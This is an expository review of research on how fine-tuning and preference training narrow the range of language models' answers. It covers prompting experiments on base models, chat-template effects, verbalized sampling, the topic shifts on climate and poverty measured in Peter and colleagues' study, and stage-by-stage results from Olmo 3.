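The summaries also supply content. If a summary includes some economists' view that occupation and hours explain the wage gap, the base model only has to write that position out. So the result with summaries can't show that the base model would have found the same positions by itself. The random examples are a better test of that, because they are three of the chat model's answers to other contested questions and contain nothing about the new one. Examples on similar questions worked no better, which again suggests that the base model was copying a way of answering more than the content of the answers.

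Word overlap doesn't measure whether an answer is balanced, so Lake and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how well the base model's answers written with summaries matched the chat model's. A 0 meant little match, a 1 meant matching content in a different format, and a 2 meant both matched. On 30 questions from each set, the average was 1.73 for the open-ended questions and 1.40 for the contested ones. The researchers also read the answers and found that those on contested questions strayed from the expected style more often. This counts slightly against the view that form is the easy part, because the base model often failed to match the chat model's form on the questions where balance matters, even with the content supplied and three examples to follow.

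The weakness may be specific to Llama 2. Mistral 7B with summaries reached 0.35 on the contested questions, equal to its tuned version's self-similarity, though this score again takes the best of five. In their stance counts, Lake and colleagues also report more "both" answers from the "aligned" models, a group that seems to include the base model with URIAL, which suggests that prompting has some success with balance itself.

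Prompting did not make the base model as repetitive as the chat model. With the summaries, its answers averaged 314 words but had a self-similarity of only 0.26. This is further evidence that length explains only part of the chat model's uniformity.

Critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis accept results like these but dispute the conclusion. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) says they show that superficial methods can align a model to some degree, but not how much of ordinary alignment is superficial. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) notes that supporters have meant different things by the hypothesis: that tuning needs little data, that it changes few parameters, or that a prompt can replace it. The paper instead proposes measuring how long a program must be to reach a given performance with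 a model's help. In tests on SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 7B, post-training made those programs much shorter.

Lake and colleagues' steps differ on that measure. URIAL adds about 1,000 tokens once, however many questions follow. The summaries add new information for every question, and someone has to run the tuned model first to get it. URIAL is therefore fairly good evidence that the base model could already produce the form of the answers, but the summaries are much weaker evidence that it could already produce the positions.

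### Balanced writing before chat models

If a base model can write a balanced answer after three examples, it presumably learned how from its pretraining text, and people wrote this way long before chat models existed. Under Wikipedia's neutrality policy, editors are supposed to give each significant view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources. In language exams, candidates discuss both views of an issue, and French students learn to write a thesis, an antithesis and a synthesis. Debate handbooks and websites such as ProCon.org list the arguments for and against school uniforms or the death penalty.

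None of these is quite like a chat model's answer. An exam essay usually has to reach a conclusion. An encyclopedia article doesn't, but it isn't a reply to someone's question. Replies in online forums and advice columns usually come from one person with one opinion. A page with the headings "Query" and "Answer" looks more like a forum than an encyclopedia, which may be why the base model tended to take a side. If so, tuning might do little more than bring the encyclopedia's style to replies, where it used to be rare.

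Nobody seems to have measured how much of this writing pretraining collections contain, or how much it affects a model's answers. *It's All Training* (2026) gives the size of English Wikipedia as about 9 billion tokens, which is less than 0.2 percent of the smallest collection in Lambert's range of 5 to 50 trillion. Developers may repeat Wikipedia several times during training, which would increase its weight. A direct test would be to remove encyclopedias, essays and pro-and-con pages from a collection, pretrain a model on the rest and see whether URIAL still produced balanced answers.

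### Chat models' writing in base models

A base model may also have learned the form from chat models. One of several routes is midtraining data that includes instructions, as Olmo 3's does.

Developers sometimes have a chat model rewrite web pages for pretraining. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Mistral 7B Instruct turned web documents into conversational questions and answers of about 550 tokens. The researchers chose this format partly to build instruction-following patterns into the data. A chat model that rewrites a one-sided page might well add qualifications or opposing views, and a base model trained on the result would learn to add them too.

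Other developers generate the material from scratch. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, the report on a base model from November 2026, describes a pretraining collection that mixes natural text with augmented web pages, solutions that a model generated or corrected, and entirely synthetic tasks with solutions. *It's All Training* describes an entirely synthetic collection that includes instruction following and answer formats. A model with 600 million parameters trained on this collection could answer multiple-choice questions without post-training. Two otherwise identical models, one trained on Wikipedia and the other on educational PDFs, could not give valid answers until they had received post-training. Encyclopedic text alone does not seem to teach models this small the form of an answer.

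Chat models' writing can also end up in a base model's training data by accident, since people have been posting it on the web since late 2022. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) warns that recent base models such as Llama and Mistral may have been trained on other models' output, and treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as relatively free of it.

The age of the model affects what a prompting experiment can show. Meta says Llama 2's pretraining data ends in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT's style probably had little influence on Lake and colleagues' results for that model. Repeating the experiment on a 2026 base model would probably give closer imitations, but they would be weaker evidence of what a network learns from human writing. Whatever the model's age, a successful prompt shows that the weights can produce the balanced form,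 but not which documents the model learned it from.

### The chat template as a cue

Unlike base models, tuned models produce assistant-like answers without help from the prompt, so prompting experiments on them test how much variety remains. Part of the uniformity in their answers depends on the chat template around the user's message.

In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five tuned models the same instructions with and without the chat template, keeping the weights the same and the temperature at 1. For six of the nine tasks, including everyday questions and unfinished stories, they measured semantic diversity, the average distance in meaning between answers to the same prompt. For the other three (news, travel and book suggestions), they measured the entropy of the topics, places or titles. Diversity was higher without the template in 41 of the 45 comparisons.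 For example, removing the template raised the semantic diversity of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.14 to 0.21 on a set of questions asking for simple explanations, and from 0.19 to 0.38 on a set of short stories.

Yun and colleagues also tested formats between these extremes. When they replaced the special tokens with meaningless ones, or with the plain words "user" and "assistant", the models recovered only some of the lost variety. Raising the temperature increased variety less with the template than without it. Telling the model to be creative increased variety on some tasks but reduced it for book suggestions.

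With the template, the models' next-token probabilities were more concentrated from early in the answer. Lin and colleagues likewise found the largest differences between base and tuned models near the start. On a contested question, an answer that opens with "Yes" will go in a different direction from one that opens with "This is a complex issue," and the template may help determine which opening the model uses.

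Removing the template adds variety but can lower quality. Yun and colleagues drew up to 32 answers to each of 805 requests and used a reward model to pick the best. At every number of samples, the best answer with the template scored higher than the best answer without it. Some of the additional variety is therefore probably worse writing, like the base model's fragment of data in reply to a question about colds. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned a small Llama model on ordinary demonstrations with all the chat formatting removed. Its answers were generally more varied than those of a model tuned and prompted with the template, and the reward model scored them higher. At least in that case, training on demonstrations didn't by itself force a trade-off between variety and quality.

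None of the nine tasks involved contested questions. It is still unknown whether a tuned model gives fewer "both" answers without its template. Researchers could easily find out by repeating the stance counts with and without the template.

### Describing a range of answers and sampling from it

Another way to look for variety in a tuned model is to ask for the whole range of answers at once. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, compared this with asking for one answer many times. In one test, they told GPT-4o to answer A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent, but it answered A in all 200 calls. When asked in a single call for a list of 20 answers, or for the probabilities, it came within 0.05 of the right proportions in total variation distance (a measure of mismatch from 0 to 1). This held for all five distributions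 they tried.

They then tested public opinion, using 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. For each question, they had GPT-4o answer as 100 different people, each with a stated age, sex, race, education, income and party, and pooled the answers. The distance from the real survey results was 0.46. When they instead asked the model how the public had answered, in one call per question, the distance fell to 0.22. The first method did worse partly because the model hardly varied its answers. In a further test with 100 pairings of a person and a question, 57 produced the same answer in all 50 attempts.

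A distance of 0.22 still means that the description put 22 percent of the public in the wrong place. The model may also be recalling published survey results rather than drawing on a broad understanding of why people disagree. But the result shows that a tuned model can contain fairly good information about how opinion divides without reproducing that division in its answers. In the invented car-free streets example, only five of the tuned model's 100 answers took a side, but the same model might estimate the residents' 55–45 split quite well if asked.

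Jang and colleagues repeated the sampling test on three base models and their tuned versions to find out whether tuning caused the failure. They measured the models' average distances from five target distributions.

| | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

In all three families, the base models matched the requested distributions better than the chat-tuned models did, but each still missed both uneven five-way targets by at least 0.30. So tuning made an existing weakness worse, and even a base model's samples do not reliably match the distribution a prompt asks for.

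The base models were prompted with three worked examples and the tuned models with their usual template, which Yun and colleagues found can reduce variety by itself. Jang and colleagues controlled for this in two model families by using the base model's prompt throughout and adding the weight changes from tuning in steps. For Qwen, the distance rose from 0.20 with none of the change to 0.46 with all of it. The weight changes therefore account for most of the gap, and the different prompts may account for the rest.

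Base models could also describe distributions. When the Llama base model wrote lists of 20 answers, its distances from the five targets ranged from 0.01 to 0.17, compared with 0.02 to 0.10 for the tuned version. Jang and colleagues conclude that the knowledge is present before tuning.

That conclusion goes too far for contested questions. The prompts in these tests included the target proportions, so a model could describe them by repeating the prompt. The survey questions do test knowledge, because the public's answers weren't in the prompt, but Jang and colleagues tried those only on tuned models. A base model could probably also estimate how Americans divide on an issue, since it trained on a great deal of text about polls, but this experiment doesn't establish that.

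### Asking for several answers with their probabilities

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) turned the same idea into a general method for getting more varied writing. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, instead of one joke. In tests on poems, stories and jokes, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one at a time. After preference training, Tülu 3 70B kept 23.8 percent of the base model's semantic diversity when asked for poems directly and 66.8 percent with verbalized sampling.

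Zhang and colleagues argue that the variety was still in the model and that ordinary requests fail to reach it because of how people rate answers. Psychologists have long found that people prefer what is familiar and easy to process. Annotators may therefore give higher marks to more typical text even when it is no better, a tendency the researchers call typicality bias. They model it by adding a term to the reward:

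r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x)

Here r_true is the real quality of the answer, π_ref is the model before preference training, and α is the strength of the bias. (They also include a noise term, which doesn't affect what follows.) With this reward, the known optimum for preference training becomes

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

If α is above zero, γ is above 1, and training shifts probability toward the answers that were already more common among those of equal quality, much as lowering the temperature does. This would happen even with a perfect reward model, because the ratings themselves are biased.

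To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers from a public dataset in which annotators had rated correctness and helpfulness separately. Annotators tended to rate the answer with the higher probability under a base model as more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero. But equally correct answers can differ in clarity or relevance, and a base model will usually give muddled text a lower probability, so some of the measured bias may be a reasonable preference for better writing. The estimates also use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so they can't be put directly into the formula to predict how much variety training will remove.

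Typicality bias also can't explain why tuned models write balanced answers. The invented base model wrote 50 yes answers, 40 no answers and 5 that gave both sides. If all of these were equally good, each kind counted as a single answer, and γ were 3, the tuned model's shares would be proportional to 50³, 40³ and 5³, or about 66 percent yes, 34 percent no and less than 0.1 percent both. The bias alone would therefore nearly eliminate the balanced answers. They could become standard only if annotators actually preferred them, or preferred something that goes with them such as length, or if the model had already learned them in supervised fine-tuning. Typicality bias could then make the balanced answers resemble one another, with the same two stock sides each time.

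Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always narrow a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's output can be too varied or too uniform for a given dataset, and that fine-tuning can reduce either problem.

It is also unclear whether the probabilities in Zhang and colleagues' prompt help much. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared their method, verbalized sampling, with a plain request for every answer, using questions that have many correct answers. With up to 1,000 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 94.1 percent of the correct answers when asked plainly and 92.0 percent with the original version of verbalized sampling. In Zhang and colleagues' own study, people rated the variety of pairs of jokes from 1 to 4. The average was 1.83 for single requests, 2.93 for plain lists and 3.01 for lists with probabilities, so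 nearly all of the gain came from asking for a list. For poems, however, the probabilities accounted for most of the gain.

When a model writes a list, it can avoid repeating earlier answers because they are in its context, unlike in repeated sampling. Variety within a list therefore shows that the model can produce alternatives, but not how often it would produce each one across separate samples. The stated probabilities may partly indicate this. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet for a list of US states with probabilities, those probabilities came close to how often each state appears in a large pretraining collection. No similar check exists for arguments about contested issues.

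Most people who use a chatbot will never ask for five answers with probabilities. Someone who types "Should the city expand car-free streets?" gets the model's default response, written inside its chat template, and usually reads only one. A tuned model that can list six positions when asked may still mention the same two in every ordinary reply. Researchers can detect this only by counting the positions that appear in ordinary replies.

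## Which positions appear less often after tuning

In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) recorded which solutions to climate change the base and tuned versions of eight open model families named, and how often. They started from the idea of "generative monoculture", a term that Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025) introduced in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* for output much less varied than a model's training data, such as only positive reviews of a book that divided its readers. Peter and colleagues compared the tuned models' answers with those of the base models instead of with the training data, so that they could put nearly the same questions to every model.

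### Sorting the answers into 48 topics

The families were Llama 3, Mistral, OLMo 3, Apertus, Gemma 2 and 3, and Qwen 2.5 and 3. The team took a base model and its tuned version from each, with roughly 7 to 12 billion parameters, plus larger tuned models with up to 80 billion. They combined four adjectives, four nouns and four goals into 64 wordings of one request. In one wording, they asked the models to describe in a sentence the most promising concrete pathway to resolve the climate crisis. Each model answered each wording 50 times at a temperature of 1, for a total of 3,200 answers per model.

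OpenAI's GPT-5 mini then picked out the key terms in each answer that addressed the question, such as "solar power" or "plant-based diet". The researchers sorted 12,000 of these terms into 48 topics, using automatic clustering that they corrected by hand. Software then assigned each remaining term to the topic of the terms closest to it in meaning. In a manual check, about 89 percent of the assignments were correct.

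To measure variety, the team pooled all the key terms from a model's 50 answers to one wording, repeats included, and averaged the distance in meaning between every pair. They call this average the semantic spread. Suppose three answers yield "solar power", "wind power" and "land reform", with distances of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.8 between them (invented figures). The spread is 0.63. If the third answer had yielded "solar power" again, the distances would be 0.3, 0.3 and 0, for a spread of 0.2.

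The spread doesn't show which topics disappeared. For that, the team counted how many of the 50 answers mentioned each topic and fitted a regression of this form:

log(p / (1 − p)) = baseline + effect of tuning + family + wording

Here p is the probability that an answer mentions the topic, and p/(1 − p) is the odds. The family term accounts for any tendency that a family's base and tuned versions share, and the wording term accounts for phrasings that make every model more likely to mention a topic. The effect of tuning is a log-odds ratio, which is positive if tuned models mention the topic more often than base models and negative if they mention it less. Larger tuned models have a separate effect.

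### More renewable energy, less economics and politics

The base models' responses varied most, the small tuned models' varied less, and the larger tuned models' varied least. After tuning, alternative economic systems, socio-political approaches and nuclear energy appeared less often, while renewable energy was among the topics that increased most.

In the printed examples, a base version of Gemma 2 generated a proposal to transform society as a whole, with a fair transition for everyone affected, while the tuned version generated one for renewable energy and carbon capture. The OLMo 3 base model generated an argument that economic growth was to blame and that other solutions were just short-term politics.

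The topic names are a little misleading. "Alternative economic system" covers green finance and diversified economies as well as basic income, and "socio-political approaches" includes general phrases such as "collective action" and "political will". Degrowth, governance and state-led action are separate topics. A fall in the first two topics therefore doesn't show that tuned models stopped proposing government action.

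Separate research gives some support for the pattern in tuned models. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026), a study of environmental attitudes in language models, cites 2025 work by van der Ven and colleagues, who found that chatbots preferred incremental, technocratic solutions and avoided holding powerful economic actors responsible. That finding covers only chatbots, so it can't show whether post-training causes the pattern.

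The result for nuclear energy is less general. Peter and colleagues also tested four newer models, which they call "leading" (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick). These mentioned nuclear power much more often than the other tuned models did, and promoted carbon pricing more. Without their base versions, it is impossible to tell whether the difference comes from pretraining or post-training, but it suggests that tuning need not reduce mentions of nuclear energy. Alternative economics and socio-political approaches, by contrast, were if anything rarer in the newer models.

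The team repeated the comparison for poverty and homelessness, using 64 topics and only the base models and the larger tuned ones. The average spread fell from 0.71 to 0.59, the same drop as if about one pair of terms in six had become identical and the rest had not changed. Universal basic income and job retraining appeared more often after tuning (log-odds ratios of 3.3 and 2.4), while landlord reform and pension reform appeared less often (−3.1 and −3.3).

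Peter and colleagues say that decision-makers see fewer options when reforms, such as those to landlordship, are under-reported. But a universal basic income would change an economy more than most pension reforms would, so tuning doesn't simply favor modest proposals over radical ones. Much also depends on how each study sorts terms into topics. The climate study counts basic income under alternative economic systems, a topic that appeared less often after tuning. The poverty study splits basic income terms between one topic for the full phrase and another that includes the abbreviation "UBI".

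### What a log-odds ratio of 3.8 means

The log-odds ratio for renewable energy in the larger tuned models was 3.8. Since e^3.8 is about 44.7, Peter and colleagues write that the topic was about 44.7 times more likely to appear, and they say "almost 50 times" in their conclusion. This is a mistake, because 44.7 multiplies the odds, not the probability.

Suppose that the base models name renewable energy in 20 percent of their answers. The odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying by 44.7 gives odds of 11.2, and converting back gives a probability of 11.2/12.2, or 0.92. The topic has gone from 20 percent of answers to 92 percent, which is 4.6 times as often. It couldn't have become 45 times as common, since that would put it in about 900 percent of answers. In general, if p₀ is the old probability and OR is the odds ratio, the new probability is

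p₁ = OR · p₀ / (1 − p₀ + OR · p₀)

The next table applies this to four invented starting points. The last column uses the log-odds ratio that Peter and colleagues give for nuclear energy, −2.0, which divides the odds by about 7.4.

| Share of base answers naming the topic (invented) | Share after a log-odds ratio of 3.8 | Share after a log-odds ratio of −2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 70% | 0.7% |
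| 20% | 92% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 98% | 12% |

The same confusion has a long history in medicine. In *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios*, Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues (2011) describe a study where the odds ratio for referral to a heart procedure was 0.6 for Black patients compared with white patients. A newspaper reported that doctors were 40 percent less likely to refer Black patients, when the true figure was 7 percent. Their rule of thumb is that an odds ratio approximates a ratio of probabilities well only when the outcome occurs in less than about 10 percent of cases.

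So the correction matters a great deal for renewable energy and much less for the topics that fell, if these were rare to begin with. A topic that drops from 5 percent of answers to 0.7 percent has become about seven times rarer. That is a small change in percentage points compared with the rise of renewable energy, but in 3,200 answers, mentions would fall from 160 to about 23.

### One best solution in one sentence

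Every prompt was a request for a one-sentence answer giving the best, most efficient, most promising or recommended solution. A model has to choose a solution to answer, so the experiment measures the spread of choices across many samples. It can't show what a tuned model would include in a 400-word answer on ways to address climate change, which might well discuss economic reform and nuclear power alongside solar panels. The results therefore mostly concern distributional pluralism rather than Overton pluralism.

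Naming renewable energy nearly every time may also be reasonable, since a well-informed adviser will keep recommending the same measure if most of the evidence favors it. But "best" could mean cheapest, fastest, fairest or easiest to get through a parliament, and informed people disagree about which of these should count most. Peter and colleagues deliberately left the wording ambiguous to see which interpretation the models' answers would reflect.

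The researchers also tried to widen the range of answers from the four newer models. Each model listed 15 ideas, revised the list to make the ideas bolder and more different from each other, and then answered the original one-sentence question. The final answers varied more, but alternative economics and socio-political approaches still almost never appeared. The researchers scored only the final sentence, so some of these ideas may have been in the lists but left out of the answers.

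Peter and colleagues conclude that tuned models put energy and infrastructure ahead of social change. The wording of the prompts probably explains some of the emphasis on infrastructure, because every prompt contained the word "concrete", which can also mean the building material. When asked for the best concrete solution to survive climate change, the tuned OLMo 3 recommended a reinforced concrete structure. In the one brainstorm that the paper prints, the first list includes zero-carbon concrete mixes and a substitute for cement. One of the 48 topics covers materials science, and its typical terms include "low-carbon concrete" and "fly ash".

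The prompts also differed. The tuned models got a direct instruction, while the base models got "If I had to describe", followed by the request and then "I would write the following:". This wording sounds like the start of a personal opinion, and people giving their opinion online may be more inclined to blame capitalism than people writing a briefing. Jang and colleagues checked a similar difference in prompts and found that the weights accounted for most of the gap, but their task was to match stated proportions. The obvious control would be to give the tuned models the base models' opening.

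The regression also assumes that tuning shifts a topic by the same amount in all eight families, though it allows each family its own starting level. If tuning raised a topic sharply in some families and hardly at all in others, the published uncertainty ranges would be too narrow. This could matter for topics with small effects but is unlikely to matter for renewable energy, where the effect is very large.

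### Noise in the baseline

As in the earlier comparisons, off-topic answers can inflate the base models' variety. The key-term step corrects for this in the spread measure, because an answer with no relevant terms adds nothing to the spread. In a check of 195 answers, GPT-5 mini found 94 percent of the terms the researchers marked by hand.

In the regression, however, each count is out of all 50 answers. If half of the base models' answers were off-topic, a topic that appeared in 20 percent of them would appear in 40 percent of the relevant ones. The rise to 92 percent would then correspond to an odds ratio of about 17 instead of 44.7. Part of the gain for renewable energy may therefore reflect tuned models answering the question more reliably. For topics that appeared less often after tuning, off-topic answers lower the base models' counts, so the drop among relevant answers would be larger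 than reported.

The filter keeps answers that are relevant but poor. One sample from the Qwen3 base model predicts four degrees of warming if people keep eating animals and ends in a muddled sentence about thousands of species dying off. The sample still counts as support for a plant-based diet.

A base model isn't a neutral baseline. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) reports that one base model already gave the liberal group's position on 82 percent of held-out political questions. A topic that appears less often after tuning than in the base model isn't necessarily less common than it is among experts or the public. Peter and colleagues accept that their baseline can't establish whether a solution is good, but they argue that it is cautious because a base model is already a compressed version of what people have written.

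### Larger models

The larger tuned models narrowed more in this experiment, but size may not be the reason, because several of them were also newer. For instance, the large counterpart to Mistral 7B was Mistral Medium 3.1, a much later product. Chat templates may also have contributed. The team ran the large models through an online service, which would normally add a template, but mentions adding template markers to only one of the small tuned models. Yun and colleagues found that a template reduces variety by itself.

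*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison by pairing each base model with its own tuned version at four sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters for Qwen2.5 and from 1 to 70 billion for Llama 3. The models wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time". Another model labeled each story's location, genre, main character's name and five other features, and the researchers used the entropy of these labels to measure variety. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger tuned models wrote less varied stories. Asking for brainstorming or for several stories at once narrowed the gap but did not close it.

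Springer and colleagues think this happens because the examples used in supervised fine-tuning cover a narrower range than the pretraining text, and a larger model fits them more closely. Consistent with this, they also found that models wrote less varied stories when they fitted the tuning data better or had trained on more of it. Those results are about stories, not political positions, but the same reasoning would apply to tuning examples that keep recommending renewable energy.

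### Different answers and different views

Fifty different answers could come from fifty points of view, or from a single uncertain one sampled fifty times. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) tried to distinguish these cases with two tests from psychology. In the first, each participant twice chose a color to go with a word, such as "chalk" or "obligation". A person's two choices tend to be closer to each other than to other people's choices, which suggests that individuals have different associations and aren't all guessing from a shared one.

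The researchers simulated 150 participants per model by changing the temperature or the text before the question, for example by describing a person's age, race, hometown and job. They measured the difference between variation within a participant and variation across participants. The human average was 15.82, and every model scored far lower. Preference training lowered the models' scores by about 0.5.

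In the second test, participants judged which of two animals or politicians was more like a third, and a statistical model estimated the probability that the group held more than one concept of each. For people, the probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Most language models had much lower probabilities, and preference training lowered them by a further 0.08 on average. The language models also generally did not show more variety for politicians than for animals. Murthy and colleagues speculate that developers pay more attention to political subjects during alignment.

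Pairs of simulated participants agreed with each other no more often than pairs of people did, and sometimes less. So the answers varied a lot, but they didn't form distinct, consistent views. The same could be true of the base models in the climate experiment. A model that mentions degrowth in one sample and carbon capture in the next may have no coherent position behind either, and counting topics can't show whether it does.

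However, this study provides little evidence about base models. Four of its five pairs compare one tuned model with another that had more preference training. The only base model, Llama 2 7B, gave so many invalid replies that the researchers dropped it from both tests. The results therefore suggest that preference training causes a small further loss of variety, at least in models with seven billion parameters, but that most of the gap between the models' variety and that of humans existed before this training.

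### Counting only the good answers

Lake and colleagues attributed much of the lost variety to quality control. If that is right, a fair comparison should ignore variety that comes from bad answers. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) built a measure that does this, called effective semantic diversity, in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*. They gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks, each of which described an input and let the model decide what to do with it, and drew 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran without errors and produced output on every test input. Two programs counted as different only if their outputs differed.

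In its simplest form, the score is the number of distinct valid programs divided by the number drawn. In an invented example, 8 of a base model's 32 programs work and all 8 do different things, while 28 of a tuned model's 32 programs work but only 14 are distinct. The tuned model scores higher (14/32, or 0.44) than the base model (8/32, or 0.25), even though half of the tuned model's working programs are duplicates and none of the base model's are.

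When the researchers measured differences between programs without regard to quality, tuned models were less varied than base models by 1.53 standard deviations. Tuned models scored 1.34 standard deviations higher on effective diversity because they produced more valid programs. Among valid programs, models with preference training repeated themselves more than models with only supervised fine-tuning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports a similar split, attributing much of the lost diversity on mathematics tasks to the removal of wrong solutions.

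Shypula and colleagues found the same reversal on 100 story prompts, but a language model had to judge the quality of the stories. Each pair's score was the product of the two stories' quality ratings and their difference in content. Two base-model stories with a quality of 0.4 and a difference of 0.8 would score 0.13, and two tuned stories with a quality of 0.8 and a difference of 0.4 would score 0.26. The tuned pair would score twice as high despite differing half as much, because the formula multiplies by quality twice. If the judge prefers the polished style of tuned models, that preference will raise their diversity scores.

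Whether any of this counts in favor of tuned models on contested questions depends on what makes an answer good. Running a program shows whether it works, but no test of that kind can settle whether landlord reform is a good response to homelessness, and marking it down as impractical takes a side. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026), a survey of research on variety in model output, makes the related point that a lack of variation is a virtue when a question has one correct answer and a fault when the aim is to represent a population.

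People agree more easily on what is irrelevant than on what is good. Peter and colleagues excluded irrelevant terms from their measure of spread, and the tuned models still had less spread than the base models, so the removal of irrelevant terms can't explain the whole loss. A stricter test would have people with opposing views on climate policy decide in advance which proposals deserve consideration, then count how often each appears in the relevant answers from the base and tuned versions of a model.

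## Following one model through its training stages

Comparing a base model with its finished chat version measures the total effect of post-training, but not the effect of each stage. To measure each stage, researchers need the model's intermediate versions, which most companies keep private. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released them for Olmo 3, along with the training data. Developers' written rules are also useful, because they describe the behavior that developers want post-training to produce.

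### Written rules on contested topics

OpenAI sets out its rules in a public document, the Model Spec, which it revised on October 29, 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the new version groups its guidance under five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI retired most of the detailed guidance on style but, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), kept objectivity as one of its stronger defaults. Users and developers can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one merely because it predicts that they would like it.

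The strength of a default depends on what can override it. In the previous year's edition, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), some defaults can be overridden only by an explicit instruction. Others, called guidelines, can also be overridden by hints in the context, so a request to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing. Under the 2026 rules, according to the Spanish-language news report *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores como un humano* (Infobae, 2026), a user's comments and context count as evidence of the style that person prefers, but not as a request for a slanted answer.

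The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes an example from the new spec. A user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision on how far courts should defer to government agencies. The recommended answer explains what the decision does, then says that supporters think it makes judges take responsibility again and keeps agencies in check, while critics expect weaker regulation and more lawsuits. The answer marked as bad just complains that the court's conservative majority has made the agencies' work much harder.

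The recommended answer is only two sentences long, and Lake and colleagues would have labeled it "both". A model that always followed the example would give every user the same two sides. The rule therefore favors something like Overton pluralism by default, and steerability on request, over distributional pluralism. But the example is easy, with two well-known camps, and doesn't show how to decide how many positions to mention or what to do when most of the evidence is on one side. thezvi similarly complains that many of the new examples have such obvious answers that they don't teach the model how to handle difficult cases. The same post contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, which puts more emphasis on character and virtue.

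OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect its Model Spec. Researchers also can't tell from a written rule whether a balanced answer comes from the demonstrations, the preference pairs or something the base model could already do. To find out, they have to test the model after each training stage.

### Three training lines from one base model

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras compared 13 versions of the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. One was the base model, and the other 12 came from training it further in three different ways.

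The Think line leads to a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. For SFT, Ai2 used about 2.3 million examples of such reasoning, all generated by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. It then trained the model with DPO on about 200,000 preference pairs, followed by reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts with rewards that a program could check.

The Instruct line, which produces a model that answers directly, has the same three stages but different data. Its SFT started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint rather than the base model, and used about 2.2 million examples without reasoning. These came from a wider range of sources, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. A GPT model also judged some of its roughly 260,000 preference pairs. So although OpenAI's rules don't apply to Olmo, it could have learned from this data how OpenAI's models handle contested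 topics.

The six RL-Zero models skipped SFT and DPO and went from the base model to reinforcement learning, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a general set of tasks.

Karouzos and colleagues gave all 13 models prompts from 15 tasks, including summarizing news, solving math problems, programming and writing stories, and drew 16 answers to each prompt. For the Think models, they scored only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. They used a temperature of 0.6 throughout, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0. As in Lake and colleagues' experiment, the lower temperature probably reduced the variety of the base model's answers, so the measured losses of variety may be too small.

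The main measure was semantic diversity, the same average distance in meaning that Yun and colleagues used. The related Vendi score expresses variety as an effective number of different answers. If the 16 answers formed two groups of 8, identical within each group but completely different between groups, the score would be 2. With a 12–4 split, it would be about 1.75. The researchers also counted distinct words and phrases, and used a classifier to judge whether one answer in a pair contradicted the other or followed from it. A score above 1 on this last measure means that contradictions predominate.

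### Losses at each stage

Semantic diversity averaged 0.32 for the base model, 0.12 for the finished Think model and 0.11 for the finished Instruct model. The next table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Training line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
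| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Earlier studies variously attributed the loss to SFT, DPO or training on rewards. These results suggest that they could all be right about the models they tested, because the same method caused different amounts of loss with different data. In the Think line, nearly all the loss came from SFT on two models' reasoning. This is to be expected, since SFT trains a model to reproduce its teachers' answers, and two teachers supply a narrow range of them.

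The −38 for Instruct is misleading on its own because this line started from the Think SFT checkpoint. Its own SFT raised diversity from 38 percent of the base model's level to 62 percent, so training on demonstrations increased variety in this case. Karouzos and colleagues think the broader data was probably responsible, but they note that retraining a model that has already narrowed may have effects of its own. Ai2 would have had to train the base model directly on the Instruct data to separate the two explanations.

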